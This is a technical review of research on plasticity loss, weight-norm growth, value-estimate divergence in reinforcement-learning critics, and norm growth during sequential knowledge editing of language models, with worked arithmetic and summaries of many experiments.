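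The problem went away when the researchers lowered the learning rate on purpose, from 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, a drop chosen to roughly match the average growth in the norm. Several games showed a sharp improvement near the end of the decline, and changing the final rate often made that improvement come correspondingly earlier or later. They conclude that a critic can learn some parts of the value function only with small enough steps. This also explains why weight decay, which keeps the effective learning rate too high, can badly hurt agents of this kind.

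The benefit depends on the task staying the same. When the standard Rainbow agent played ten games in sequence and then played them all again, it did poorly on every game the second time, because weight growth had given it a learning-rate schedule suited to learning one game and then stopping. Holding the weight norm fixed largely prevented this.

### Does weight size predict the loss?

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, because a network can lose plasticity and still perform well on everything it learned earlier. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, reason that the cause must lie in the weights, because nothing else about their learner changes over time. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits while repeatedly shuffling the pixels. As the network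 lost plasticity, it also lost several advantages of its initial random weights, such as their small size and the diversity of units they provide. They treat each of these changes as a partial explanation for the loss of plasticity.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for predictors of this loss in agents that collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small maze. Each agent trained for ten rounds, and the mazes changed between rounds. Performance declined even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. Larger weights and more dead units (units that no longer respond to any input) were each associated with a larger decline. In a statistical model that combined five possible predictors, weight size still predicted performance on the training mazes, but the number of dead units no longer did.

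On new mazes the result was reversed, and only dead units remained predictive. Juliani and Ash say their analysis doesn't establish causality. Much of the variation came from comparing different remedies, and a remedy that keeps weights small usually has other effects too. If the same remedies also kept units active, the correlation with weight size would appear even if weight size had no effect.

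Later comparisons make weight size look less reliable as a warning sign. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, found that ranking methods by weight size gave different orders on two image benchmarks. In a review of earlier work, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, report that for every proposed correlate of plasticity loss, researchers can construct cases in which the correlation disappears or reverses. A rise in a critic's weight norm is therefore a reason to test whether the critic can still learn well, but is not enough to conclude that its ability to learn has declined.

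### Competing explanations

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat norm growth as one contributor among several, or as a symptom of a deeper problem. One rival explanation is stale optimizer statistics. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and after the task changes, these averages can steer updates in directions that suited the old task.

Networks lose plasticity even when researchers clear the optimizer's stale averages, so those averages can't be the only cause. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle, and reset the optimizer at every change of language. After each cycle, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. All the models, from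 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got slower at learning it. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, whereas an 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh, after about 280 billion tokens.

These models had normalization layers and weight decay, so the usual precautions did not prevent the loss. Weight growth accompanied it, as did inactive units and attention heads that were no longer useful, but the researchers found no clear cause. Larger models took longer to decline, though the delay grew less than in proportion to their size. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed throughout, so an agent can be at risk even without sudden changes of task. In a shorter test in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), language models were fine-tuned on a series of tasks, again with a fresh optimizer each time, and later tasks were only slightly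 harder to fit.

Another explanation is that individual units stop being useful. Robine and colleagues tracked how often each unit in an image classifier responded. As accuracy fell over a long series of tasks, most units stopped responding to almost anything. A unit that responds to every input is nearly as useless, because it no longer distinguishes one input from another. A method that revives silent units removed most of the silence but left many units almost always on, and it was less accurate than the other remedies compared. Balanced activity can't be the full explanation either, since the most accurate network on this benchmark had units at every level from silent to always on.

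Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, explain why a network doesn't recover from such states by itself. A fully saturated unit passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights never change. Two units that compute the same thing receive the same gradient, so they stay identical. Joudaki and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can't get a network out of either state, although a little random noise was enough to separate identical units in a simple network. They class exploding weights as a symptom, but very large incoming weights can saturate a tanh unit, so growth can also be a cause.

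The most ambitious proposal is spectral collapse. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, study how steeply the error curves in different directions around the current weights. In a simplified network, the part of the error that lies in one direction shrinks over K updates according to

remaining error = (1 − ηλ)ᴷ × starting error

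where λ measures the curvature in that direction. If ηλ is 0.01, a thousand updates remove all but 0.004% of the error. If ηλ is 0.00001, 99% of it is left. Prakash and colleagues found that before a network fails on new tasks, the curvature in most directions falls almost to zero. They regard large weights and dead units as facets of this collapse.

The formula also shows how norm growth could produce a collapse. In a normalized network, tripling the weights divides every curvature by nine. The direction with ηλ of 0.01 would then keep 33% of its error after a thousand updates. But this growth reduces every curvature by the same factor, while the collapse researchers observe is uneven. Penalizing large weights preserved plasticity in most of the settings Prakash and colleagues tried but failed on a long series of image-classification tasks. Adding a second penalty, which kept the network's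 internal signals varied, worked in all four settings. The second penalty failed in all four on its own, so controlling weight size seems necessary but not sufficient in these tests.

In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) show directly that a network can lose plasticity while its norm stays the same. A layer stretches signals by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts become very unequal during training. The researchers created this imbalance by hand in fresh networks while holding the norm constant. The fewer directions a layer transmitted strongly, the longer the network took to learn a set of digits.

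The cause of plasticity loss is unsettled, as Prakash and colleagues and Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence that norm growth causes it is unusually good in one setting, the normalized network with random labels. Kastner and colleagues' experiment shows that norm growth is not the only cause, and nobody has separated its effect in language models from that of other causes.

### Judgements that stick and judgements that swing

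Experiments on plasticity measure accuracy, prediction error or reward, so any effect on an agent's values has to be inferred. Suppose that each update removes 5% of a critic's error about some situation, and that all the critic's weights then triple. With normalization and plain gradient descent, each update has one-ninth of its earlier effect and removes only 0.56% of the error. Halving the error then takes about 125 updates instead of 14.

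In a three-layer ReLU network with no normalization or biases, tripling the weights makes the output nine times as sensitive to changes in them. The gradient for the same error is also nine times as large, so an update has roughly 81 times its former effect on the output. The update now overshoots, and an estimate that was 1 too low ends up about 3 too high. The next update makes the error larger still unless something reduces the step size. The extreme outcome is value divergence, in which a critic's estimates far exceed any reward the agent could obtain.

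With normalization, then, weight growth tends to make existing evaluations harder to change. A critic that has learned good values will be slow to lose them to a few misleading rewards, but it will be equally slow to lose bad values. Cursor dealt with Composer's broken commands by correcting how it scored the agent. A repair like that, or a deliberate revision of an agent's goals by its owners, works only while the agent can still learn from the new scores.

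Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a low effective learning rate protects early learning. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, they raised the rate again in networks where it had fallen. The networks became better at overwriting features they had learned early, and they performed better in reinforcement learning and image classification. The increase had to be temporary because a network also needs small steps to make fine adjustments. Raising the rate can therefore make an agent's settled judgements correctable again, but its good judgements are also easier to overwrite while the rate is high.

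Slow learning can even reverse a preference if it affects one part of an evaluation more than another. The database agent scores a repair by its task value minus its harm, and it prefers the safe option B, at 0.6, to the risky option A, at 0.5. Suppose the database grows, so that A's true task value rises from 1.0 to 1.3 and its true harm from 0.5 to 1.0. A's correct score is now 0.3, so B is better by a wider margin. But if the harm part has much larger weights, it learns more slowly. If it has made only a third of its adjustment when the task part has finished, the agent scores A at about 0.63 and prefers it to B. This assumes that each part learns from its own signal, because a critic that learned only from the total would correct the sum.

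Common diagnostics could miss a judgement that an agent can no longer change. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network that has to learn that one input is worth 1, another −1 and all the rest 0. The network looks almost perfectly healthy by standard measures of how varied its internal signals are, yet it makes no progress on the task, however long it trains. The construction is artificial, but it shows that an agent could remain able to learn about most things and be unable to learn which of two particular outcomes is better. To detect this, a tester would have to change the rewards for specific outcomes in a copy of the agent and check whether its evaluations changed to match.

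In a network without normalization, large weights can make evaluations change too easily. Klein and colleagues describe how such a network can generalize too broadly, so that an update about one situation also changes its output for many others. At the extreme, it gives nearly the same output for everything. Such a critic would have hardly any stable preferences. This is closer to the imbalance that the sleep comment described. A normalized critic with very large weights would seem stable by comparison, and its owners might notice the fault only when they tried to retrain it.

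An agent can have both problems if its critic has normalization in the inner layers but not after the output layer. Growth in the inner layers would make the agent slow to learn new distinctions between situations. Growth in the output layer could still enlarge or unbalance the values it assigns to situations it already distinguishes.

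## Do value estimates in reinforcement learning grow out of control without normalization?

Without normalization, a critic can produce value estimates hundreds of times larger than any return the agent has earned, but this happens only in some tasks and with some training settings. A critic learns partly from its own predictions, so an overestimate of an untried action can lead to even larger overestimates. Growing weights speed this up, but they don't seem to start it. The agent's goal stays the same, so any change in its choices depends on whether the critic still ranks actions correctly.

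### How a critic learns from its own predictions

A critic could wait until the end of an episode, add up the rewards and then correct its estimate. Most critics update after single steps instead. If an agent takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and ends up in situation s′, the critic moves Q(s, a) towards

target = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the actor would choose next. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the critic's own prediction is part of the answer it learns from. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, describe the drawback. An error in Q(s′, a′) enters the target for Q(s, a), and repeated updates can amplify it.

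The risk is greatest in off-policy learning, in which an agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. The stored rewards were actually observed, but the current actor chooses a′, and the agent may never have tried that action in that situation. If so, the buffer contains no data that could correct the critic's estimate of the action's value.

The actor makes this worse by selecting actions with high estimates. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth 0.5, and the critic's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.65. If the actor selects that action, the target is too high, even though the critic's errors average zero.

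An overestimate can then die out or grow, depending on how the network generalizes. For example, suppose a critic's output is a signal multiplied by one weight, w, which starts at 1. All rewards are 0, so every correct value is 0. The signal is 1 for the action the agent took and 1.1 for the untried action that would follow it, so the critic values them at w and 1.1w. With γ at 0.99, the target for the first action is 0.99 × 1.1w = 1.089w, which is always 8.9% above the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 0.89% per update, and after 1,000 updates it is about 7,000 times its original size. If both signals had been 1, the target would have been 0.99w, and the estimate would have shrunk toward 0, reaching 37% of its original size after the same number of updates.

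In this example, the weight and the estimate grow together because the signal is stronger for the untried action. If growth in earlier layers doubled both signals, w would grow four times as fast, by about 3.6% per update. If the two signals were equal, doubling them would not start runaway growth, provided the steps stayed small.

Agents usually protect against such errors in two ways. They compute targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and they train two critics and use the lower estimate. Both main experiments below included these protections, but estimates still diverged.

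### The limit that normalization sets

The last layer of a critic usually computes

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

where φ is the list of signals from the last hidden layer and w is the list of final weights. The result can never be larger in size than the norm of φ multiplied by the norm of w. If the network divides φ by its own norm, φ always has length 1, and so

|Q(s, a)| ≤ ‖w‖

If the final weights are 30 and 40, for example, their norm is 50, so normalization keeps every action's score between −50 and 50, whether or not the agent has tried that action. Without normalization, signals of 6 and 8 would produce a score of 500, and growth in the earlier layers could raise it further.

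Unit-length signals also stop the runaway in the one-weight example, because the untried action can no longer have a stronger signal than the tried one. This guarantee holds only when the critic learns from a single transition and changes only its last layer. Real critics learn from many transitions and change every layer, so they could still diverge. Training can also raise the limit on the estimates by enlarging w, but growth in the earlier layers no longer multiplies them.

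Layer normalization, a more common method, gives a layer's signals a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Before any learned rescaling, n signals then have a combined length of √n, so the limit on the value estimate is √n times the norm of w. For a layer of 2,048 units, this limit is about 45 times higher than when the signals are scaled to a combined length of 1.

### Estimates that exploded on familiar data

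In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues reported that agents trained heavily on a few early experiences lost the ability to learn from later ones. They called this primacy bias and attributed it to overfitting. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a different problem.

One experiment trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a popular off-policy agent that receives a bonus for keeping its actions varied, to spin an object with a simulated finger. The agent collected 1,000 random samples, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those samples alone before normal training resumed. Its value estimates started at a sensible level and then exploded, growing larger the longer this phase lasted.

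The estimates exploded even for the situations and actions in the 1,000 samples. Rewards in the task lie between 0 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no correct estimate could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, not counting the bonus for variety. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because an overfitted critic would have been accurate on those samples and wrong elsewhere.

The agents could still learn afterwards, but those with more extreme estimates took longer because they first had to unlearn them. In some runs the estimates crashed from very high to very low, and the critic's hidden signals lost much of their variety. Some of these critics recovered when new data contradicted their estimates, but others did not.

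To test whether untried actions were responsible, Hussing and colleagues penalized the actor for straying from actions in the buffer. The estimates grew much less but still became too large. The optimizer also contributed. In a version of the network with smoother units, replacing Adam with gradient descent plus momentum almost removed the divergence. RMSProp, which scales each weight's step much as Adam does, made it worse. So bootstrapping from untried actions seems to start the problem, and the optimizer can turn a moderate error into an extreme one.

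Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, both helped somewhat, but each needed tuning for the task. Agents with dropout regained much of their performance, while those with weight decay never performed very well. Weight decay is a fairly direct test of whether smaller weights solve the problem, and here they solved only part of it. It shrinks weights throughout the network even when the data support high values, and in the version with smoother units it left the estimates too low for the rewards the agent was earning.

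Scaling the last hidden layer's outputs to unit length worked much better. Even after 100,000 updates on the 1,000 samples, the estimates stayed at about the right level and the agent began learning immediately. The critic's weights were also smaller, and much of their size was in the last layer.

Value estimates also diverged in ordinary training, without this experiment's deliberately extreme initial phase. With 32 updates per step on a humanoid running task, the estimates of five SAC agents diverged at unpredictable times, some late in training. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends more on how much of the environment an agent has covered than on how much experience it has. If so, a critic that has been stable for months could still diverge when its agent encounters something new. In a few environments, estimates diverged even with one update per step, typically where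 early rewards were small and uninformative.

### Normalization compared with resets

Nikishin and colleagues had dealt with failed learning by periodically resetting the networks and retraining them from the replay buffer. On 15 simulated control tasks, Hussing and colleagues compared this with normalizing signals to unit length. Normalized agents with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as reset agents with 32, and they never discarded what they had learned.

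Resets still helped normalized agents. These agents did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of the difference. Resetting both the actor and the critic gave the best average results. Diverging value estimates were therefore a major cause of failure but not the only one, and part of the problem was in the actor.

On tasks with a simulated dog, whose body is unusually hard to control, SAC with resets did no better than acting at random. A normalized agent learned these tasks well with only one update per step. Resetting helps only if the agent can earn some reward before the next reset, and diverging value estimates seem to have prevented that on the dog tasks.

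### What Bu and colleagues counted as divergence

*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It analysed 612 training runs on five simulated walking and running tasks, with between 2 and 16 updates per step. Most runs used SAC and the rest used TD3, a related agent. The critics had no normalization and two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, instead of the usual 256. Bu and colleagues chose this size as a stress test, so their failure rates don't show how often ordinary agents diverge.

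An automatic guard stopped a run if the average size of the critic's estimates exceeded 1 million, if its loss exceeded 100 million, or if either number was no longer finite. The loss is the sum of the two critics' mean squared errors, so 100 million corresponds to a typical error of about 7,000 per estimate. The loss limit caused 155 of the 157 stops, usually when the estimates were in the hundreds of thousands.

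With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and 11 of 32 on Ant (a four-legged robot) within 80,000 steps. The runs in each group differed only in their random seeds.

These counts understate the problem. The median best return on Walker2d was 449, yet the average size of the estimates passed 10,000 in all 64 runs. In the 33 runs that the guard did not stop, the median final size was about 104,000, and in 30 of them the estimates were still rising. The errors in these runs were only slightly less extreme than in the runs the guard stopped, and none of the critics had sensible estimates.

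Bu and colleagues conclude that fast growth in estimates is not recoverable, but their evidence doesn't fully support this, because the guard stopped runs before anyone could see whether they would recover. They also continued eight Ant runs to 200,000 steps. The guard had stopped four of them before step 80,000. In the other four, the estimates peaked at between 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold without intervention, although in three they were rising again at the end. Recovery was rare, however. Estimates passed 10,000 in 246 of the SAC runs without gradient limits, and later fell to a tenth of an earlier peak in only three of those.

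Normal-sized networks did better. Bu and colleagues trained 24 Walker2d agents with the usual 256 units per layer and smaller batches, at 16 updates per step. The guard stopped none of them in 40,000 steps, and the median of their largest value estimates was 349. At the same update ratio, it had stopped all ten wide agents within 30,000 steps. The actor, the critic and the batch size all differed between the two groups, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Normal-sized critics can still diverge, as critics with 256 units per layer did in Hussing and colleagues' experiments.

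### Early warning from growth in estimates

Within each group, the critics' estimates started close together and then grew at different rates. Bu and colleagues measured this growth on a logarithmic scale between steps 5,000 and 15,000 and used it to rank the runs by how soon the guard would stop them. For pairs of runs whose order they could determine, the ranking was right 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with 50% for guessing.

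The warning came well before the failures, since the estimates in stopped runs still grew by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant after step 15,000. The ranking identified the earliest failures best. The three Walker2d runs that the guard stopped by step 40,000 had ranked second, fourth and sixth of 64, but runs that failed late had looked much like those that finished.

The share of dormant units, which hardly respond to any input, was not useful for predicting runaway value estimates. About 82% of units were dormant in a typical Walker2d critic at every update ratio, including ratios at which the guard stopped no runs within 30,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, another running task, more than three quarters of the units were dormant, yet the estimates stayed in the hundreds, the guard stopped no runs, and the agents kept improving for 60,000 steps. A critic can evidently keep learning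 with most of its units dormant, at least for a while.

Another sign of damage, a loss of variety in the critic's hidden signals, did predict failure. After learning began, it occurred in the same runs whose estimates grew fastest, and it ranked the Walker2d runs about as well as growth did. The two changes appeared at nearly the same time, so the data don't show whether one causes the other.

Weight size seems to be a less useful warning than growth in the value estimates. A forecast based on the weight norm and three other measures, but not the value estimates, was worse at distinguishing stopped runs from finished ones. Bu and colleagues didn't report how the weight norm performed by itself. The critic's output is probably the better thing to monitor in a continually learning agent, which already computes it at every update.

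But any alarm would have to be calibrated for each agent. A threshold set on Walker2d caught only 4 of the 11 failing Ant runs, and one set on Ant would have stopped 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs. For TD3, early growth predicted failure no better than chance.

Bu and colleagues also tested resets, but on HalfCheetah, where value estimates had not diverged. They replaced both critics with fresh ones every 8,000 steps in six runs and compared each with a run without resets from the same seed. By step 60,000, all six reset agents were ahead, with a median return of 1,229 against 506. But returns dipped after each reset. At step 41,000, shortly after one, the reset agents had a median return of 76, against 305 for the others. Since the estimates were already bounded, the resets must have helped in some way other than stopping value divergence.

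### Layer normalization prevented failures but lowered returns

Bu and colleagues then ran 32 new Walker2d seeds twice, once with the plain critic and once with layer normalization after each hidden layer of the critic. The table gives medians except in the first row.

| | Plain critic | Critic with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the guard stopped | 17 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Growth in estimates, steps 5,000 to 15,000 | about 40-fold | about 16-fold |
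| Largest average size of estimates | 182,000 | 5,190 |
| Dormant units at the end | 83% | 0% |
| Late return, in the 15 pairs where both runs finished | 252 | 85 |

The paired runs differed only in the critic's design, so normalization clearly prevented the extreme failures. But it didn't make the estimates accurate, since an estimate of 5,190 is still far above a return of 85. This fits the algebra, because layer normalization sets a looser limit than unit-length signals do and allows the final weights to keep growing.

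The lower return is harder to explain. Bu and colleagues used the same settings for both critics, and a normalized critic may need different ones. Lyle and colleagues found that controlling the weight norm made Rainbow play worse until they lowered its learning rate. The learning rate may also have been too high for Bu and colleagues' normalized critic, but nobody has tested this. Normalization doesn't always lower return, since it raised performance in Hussing and colleagues' experiments.

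Normalization also removed the dormant units and kept the hidden signals varied, so we can't tell from the paired runs which of these changes prevented the failures.

### When normalization matters less

Normalization matters less when an agent learns on-policy, meaning only from what its current actor does. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent, which gathers fresh data, computes its targets once, trains on the data, and then discards it. The targets combine several steps of real reward with the critic's prediction. The agent needed neither a second critic nor a slowly updated copy of the critic. Voelcker and colleagues found normalization "not as critical" as in off-policy learning, though it still improved results in most environments. The feedback explanation predicts this, because the agent takes the actions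 that its targets depend on.

Making fewer updates also gives errors less chance to build up. FlashSAC, an off-policy agent that Kim and colleagues developed for robots, can make just two updates for every 1,024 new steps. It also limits the size of its weights, signals and gradients. Kim and colleagues added five changes to a plain critic one at a time, and training became more stable as they did. The last change, holding the weights to a fixed norm, gave only modest gains, but the other four had already removed most of the instability.

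Normalization can be essential for a reason unrelated to runaway estimates. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studied robots that keep a fixed, pretrained policy and learn small corrections to it. The critic receives only the combined action, in which the correction may be a tenth the size of the original action. Normalizing the critic made its estimates roughly twice as sensitive to changes in the correction, and the robots learned much faster. Normalizing the actor gave no benefit. The critic was more vulnerable than the actor, as the weight-growth hypothesis would predict, but the cause was the small size of the corrections, not weight growth.

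The type of normalization matters too. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) trained a C51 agent on 26 Atari games, raising the number of updates per step from 0.25 to 12. Performance peaked at 2 to 4 updates and then declined, both without normalization and with layer normalization. Batch normalization, which rescales signals using averages over many examples, worked much better when combined with fixed-norm weights. At 8 updates per step, this version scored 11.5 times as high over training as the ordinary agent did at 0.25.

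C51 expresses every estimate as probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so its estimates can't grow without limit. Something else must have caused its decline at high update ratios, so value divergence doesn't explain every failure of heavily trained critics.

Normalization can also introduce errors. When Palenicek and colleagues' agent computed its targets with stored averages from earlier data, its performance over training was 48% of the unnormalized agent's, compared with 154% when it used averages from the current data. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes a related problem in agents with a separate actor, where the critic's estimates become more biased if it scores the actor's new actions using averages from the replay buffer.

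Estimates that are too low also cause trouble. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its normal size. The critics then undervalued actions, and the agents explored less and collected poorer data. Using the average or the higher of the two critics' estimates, instead of the usual lower one, often improved performance. Layer normalization, weight decay and resets often corrected some of the underestimation but did little for performance. Taking the lower estimate can therefore make an agent too cautious, and it is not enough to stop estimates from growing out of control.

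### When a wrong estimate changes a choice

The reward stayed the same in all these experiments. A diverging critic misjudges how well each action serves a fixed goal, which is different from acquiring a new goal. One way to distinguish the two is to give the agent accurate information about what its actions lead to. If it then returns to its old choices, it had misestimated the actions, because a changed goal would persist after the correction.

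Large errors may also leave an agent's choices unchanged if they are only scale drift. This may be why Bu and colleagues found almost no relationship between early growth in estimates and an agent's best return. On Walker2d, the runs that the guard stopped had a median best return of 486, compared with 424 for the others. But estimates were badly inflated in every run, and Bu and colleagues didn't compare these returns with those of critics whose estimates stayed small. In one longer HalfCheetah run, estimates passed 6,000 and the return fell from a best of 932 to −354. The other three runs kept estimates of about 300 or less and ended at or near their best returns.

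Scale drift matters when an agent balances its value estimates against a term with a fixed weight, as SAC can do with its bonus for varied actions. Voelcker and colleagues point out that if the bonus and the limit on policy changes keep fixed weights while returns grow, the agent gradually ignores both. Diverging estimates would have the same effect. Many versions of SAC counteract this by automatically adjusting the weight of the bonus. A fixed safety threshold, such as a rule to ask a person before any action that scores below a set value, has no such adjustment.

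An agent's choices can reverse when value errors differ between actions, and bootstrapping tends to make them differ. Suppose one plan leads to a familiar action worth 0.6 and another leads to ten untried actions worth 0.5 each. With the random errors described earlier, the critic estimates the second plan's value at about 0.65, so the agent chooses it. The critic therefore overvalues plans that end among untested options, even if its weights haven't grown. If untried actions also produce stronger signals, growth in the final weights widens the gap.

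An agent that acts on such an error usually corrects it, because it tries the overrated action, receives less reward than the critic predicted, and lowers the estimate. Value divergence is therefore less dangerous for an agent that keeps gathering new experience than for one that trains repeatedly on old data. But the correction comes too late if a single attempt does lasting harm, and doesn't happen at all if the harm doesn't affect the reward. In the database example, the agent has to carry out a repair that loses records before it learns that the repair was a bad choice.

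None of these experiments tested whether a critic's ranking of actions reversed as its estimates grew. Ma and colleagues came closest, but a critic that responds more strongly to small differences between actions could still rank them wrongly. Researchers could test this directly in a simulator by saving a set of situations, trying several actions from each, continuing with the same policy every time and recording the actual returns. They could then compare the true ranking with the critic's throughout training, with and without normalization. It would be scale drift if the critic's ranking stayed correct while its estimates grew out of control. If untried or risky actions rose in the ranking, that would be direction drift, and researchers could shrink the critic's weights to see how much of the drift depended on their size.

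## When language models are updated repeatedly, does weight growth or the training data change their values?

The evidence favours the training data over weight growth as the cause. Researchers can push a language model's expressed opinions in either direction by changing the examples it learns from. Weights grow most when engineers edit facts into a model one after another, but the main studies of that growth measured knowledge and general ability, not values. Training on mathematics and code, which has no content about values, also shifts how models behave on tests of values, so growth could still contribute.

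### Editing facts into a model

When a model has one fact wrong, engineers can change a few of its matrices (grids of weights) instead of retraining it. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with the false statement that Malaysia's capital is Singapore. The editing program first searches, without changing any weights, for an internal signal that would make the model answer "Singapore". It then alters a matrix so that "Malaysia" produces this signal, while changing the matrix's response to other inputs as little as possible.

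Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 such edits to Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in batches of 100. Under MEMIT, a widely used editing method, the norm of the edited matrices grew to more than ten times its original size. Under AlphaEdit, a newer method intended for long series of edits, it about doubled. The norm rose with every update. The edits didn't change the model's other matrices.

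This is growth in one part of a network relative to the rest, which is the kind that can change relative judgements. Each layer of a transformer adds its outputs to a running total:

h = h₀ + Σaᵢ + Σmᵢ

Here h₀ is the signal for the input text, and aᵢ and mᵢ are the outputs of layer i's attention and feed-forward modules. Edits change the feed-forward modules of a few layers. Before editing, layer 8's feed-forward output made up about 1% of the combined size of all these outputs. After 10,000 edits, it made up 7% under AlphaEdit and almost 40% under MEMIT. The five layers edited under MEMIT together accounted for 85%. A normalization layer rescales the total but does not change these shares.

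Gupta and colleagues use the term "importance hacking" for edits that succeed partly by making the edited layers outweigh the rest of the model. Something similar could happen to values. If a model's judgement of harm depended mainly on unedited layers, that judgement would have less influence on the final answer as the weights in the edited layers grew.

### Growth that feeds on itself

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* explains why the growth accelerates. In the simplest version of the method, each edit changes the squared norm of the matrix W as follows:

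|Wₙ|² = |Wₙ₋₁|² + (|v′|² − |v|²) / |k|²

Here k is the signal that represents the question, v is the matrix's output for it before the edit, and v′ is the output after the edit. The matrix grows whenever the new output is larger than the old one. In measurements, both outputs grew with the matrix, but the new one grew faster. Each edit therefore adds a roughly constant percentage to the squared norm. At 0.2% per edit, for example, 2,000 edits would multiply the norm itself by about 7.4. The norms of Llama-3 and GPT-J, an older open model, did grow roughly exponentially under MEMIT. This is much faster than the square-root growth that normalization produces in ordinary training.

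The paper's remedy, Norm-Anchor Scaling, rescales v′ before each edit to the length typical of edits to the original model, without changing its direction. If the matrix grows, its old outputs grow too, but the new ones don't, so further edits start to shrink the matrix. Its norm settles at a finite level, much as it does under Oja's rule.

On Llama3-8B, anchoring also delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to more than 21,000. It hardly affected the success of single edits, so it didn't work merely by making each edit weaker. But MEMIT still collapsed after anchoring had suppressed the explosive growth, which suggests that growth was not the only problem.

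Gupta and colleagues tried a different remedy, penalizing edits for how far they move the matrix. With MEMIT on Llama3-8B, the penalty raised an overall editing score from 50 to 72 out of 100 after 10,000 edits. It helped AlphaEdit much less. They call the penalty a norm constraint, but it also restrains changes that leave the matrix's size the same, so the improvement can't be attributed to limiting size alone. Without the penalty, stopping the optimization for each fact as soon as it became the model's most likely answer raised MEMIT's score from 50 to 57, so overfitting was part of the problem.

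### Does size or direction do the damage?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute the collapse of repeatedly edited models to changes in the direction of their weights. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, scaled by the channel's strength. In Llama3-8B, keeping only the strongest channels, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tests. Random disturbances to these channels did far more damage than disturbances of the same size to the weak ones.

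They then made 2,000 edits to the model with MEMIT. Its performance held up for roughly the first 1,000 but had almost completely collapsed by the end. Over the same period, the strongest channels rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original directions. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues developed REVIVE, which removes any part of an edit that involves the strongest channels. With REVIVE, models kept an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits.

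REVIVE also prevented most of the growth. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one matrix in GPT-J rose from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. Anchoring, which controls size, also keeps the model's internal signals close to their original pattern. Growth and rotation happen together, and each remedy reduces both, so these experiments can't establish which one causes the damage.

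The total size of the weights seems to be a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost. Matrices edited with AlphaEdit only doubled in size in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, yet Zhang and colleagues found that Llama3 models edited with AlphaEdit lost their general abilities completely after 8,000 edits. Growth can also be very uneven. In GPT-J, the norm of the matrix rose almost 200-fold while the sum of its weights' absolute values rose less than sixfold, which can happen only if a small share of the weights accounts for most of the growth.

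All three papers measured whether the model gave the new answers, whether it still did so when the question was rephrased, and whether related facts stayed intact. They also tested general abilities, such as judging grammar or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. None of them measured values. A future test of values would be most informative before the model collapses, because a model that fails at everything has no stable preferences to measure. The test would also have to separate values from beliefs. If an edit makes a model treat a dangerous drug as safe, the model may recommend the drug even though its aversion to harm hasn't changed.

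### Ordinary training on neutral data

Weights also grow when training updates the whole model. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Llama-2 7B trained on 20 billion tokens of computer code or on 110,000 programming questions and answers. The norms of the attention and feed-forward matrices rose in every case. The growth didn't harm performance, and they suggest this is because all the matrices grew together. This explanation fits the algebra of uniform growth, but they didn't test it. Cursor's agent, Composer, is closer to this case than to fact editing, because Cursor updates all of Composer's weights.

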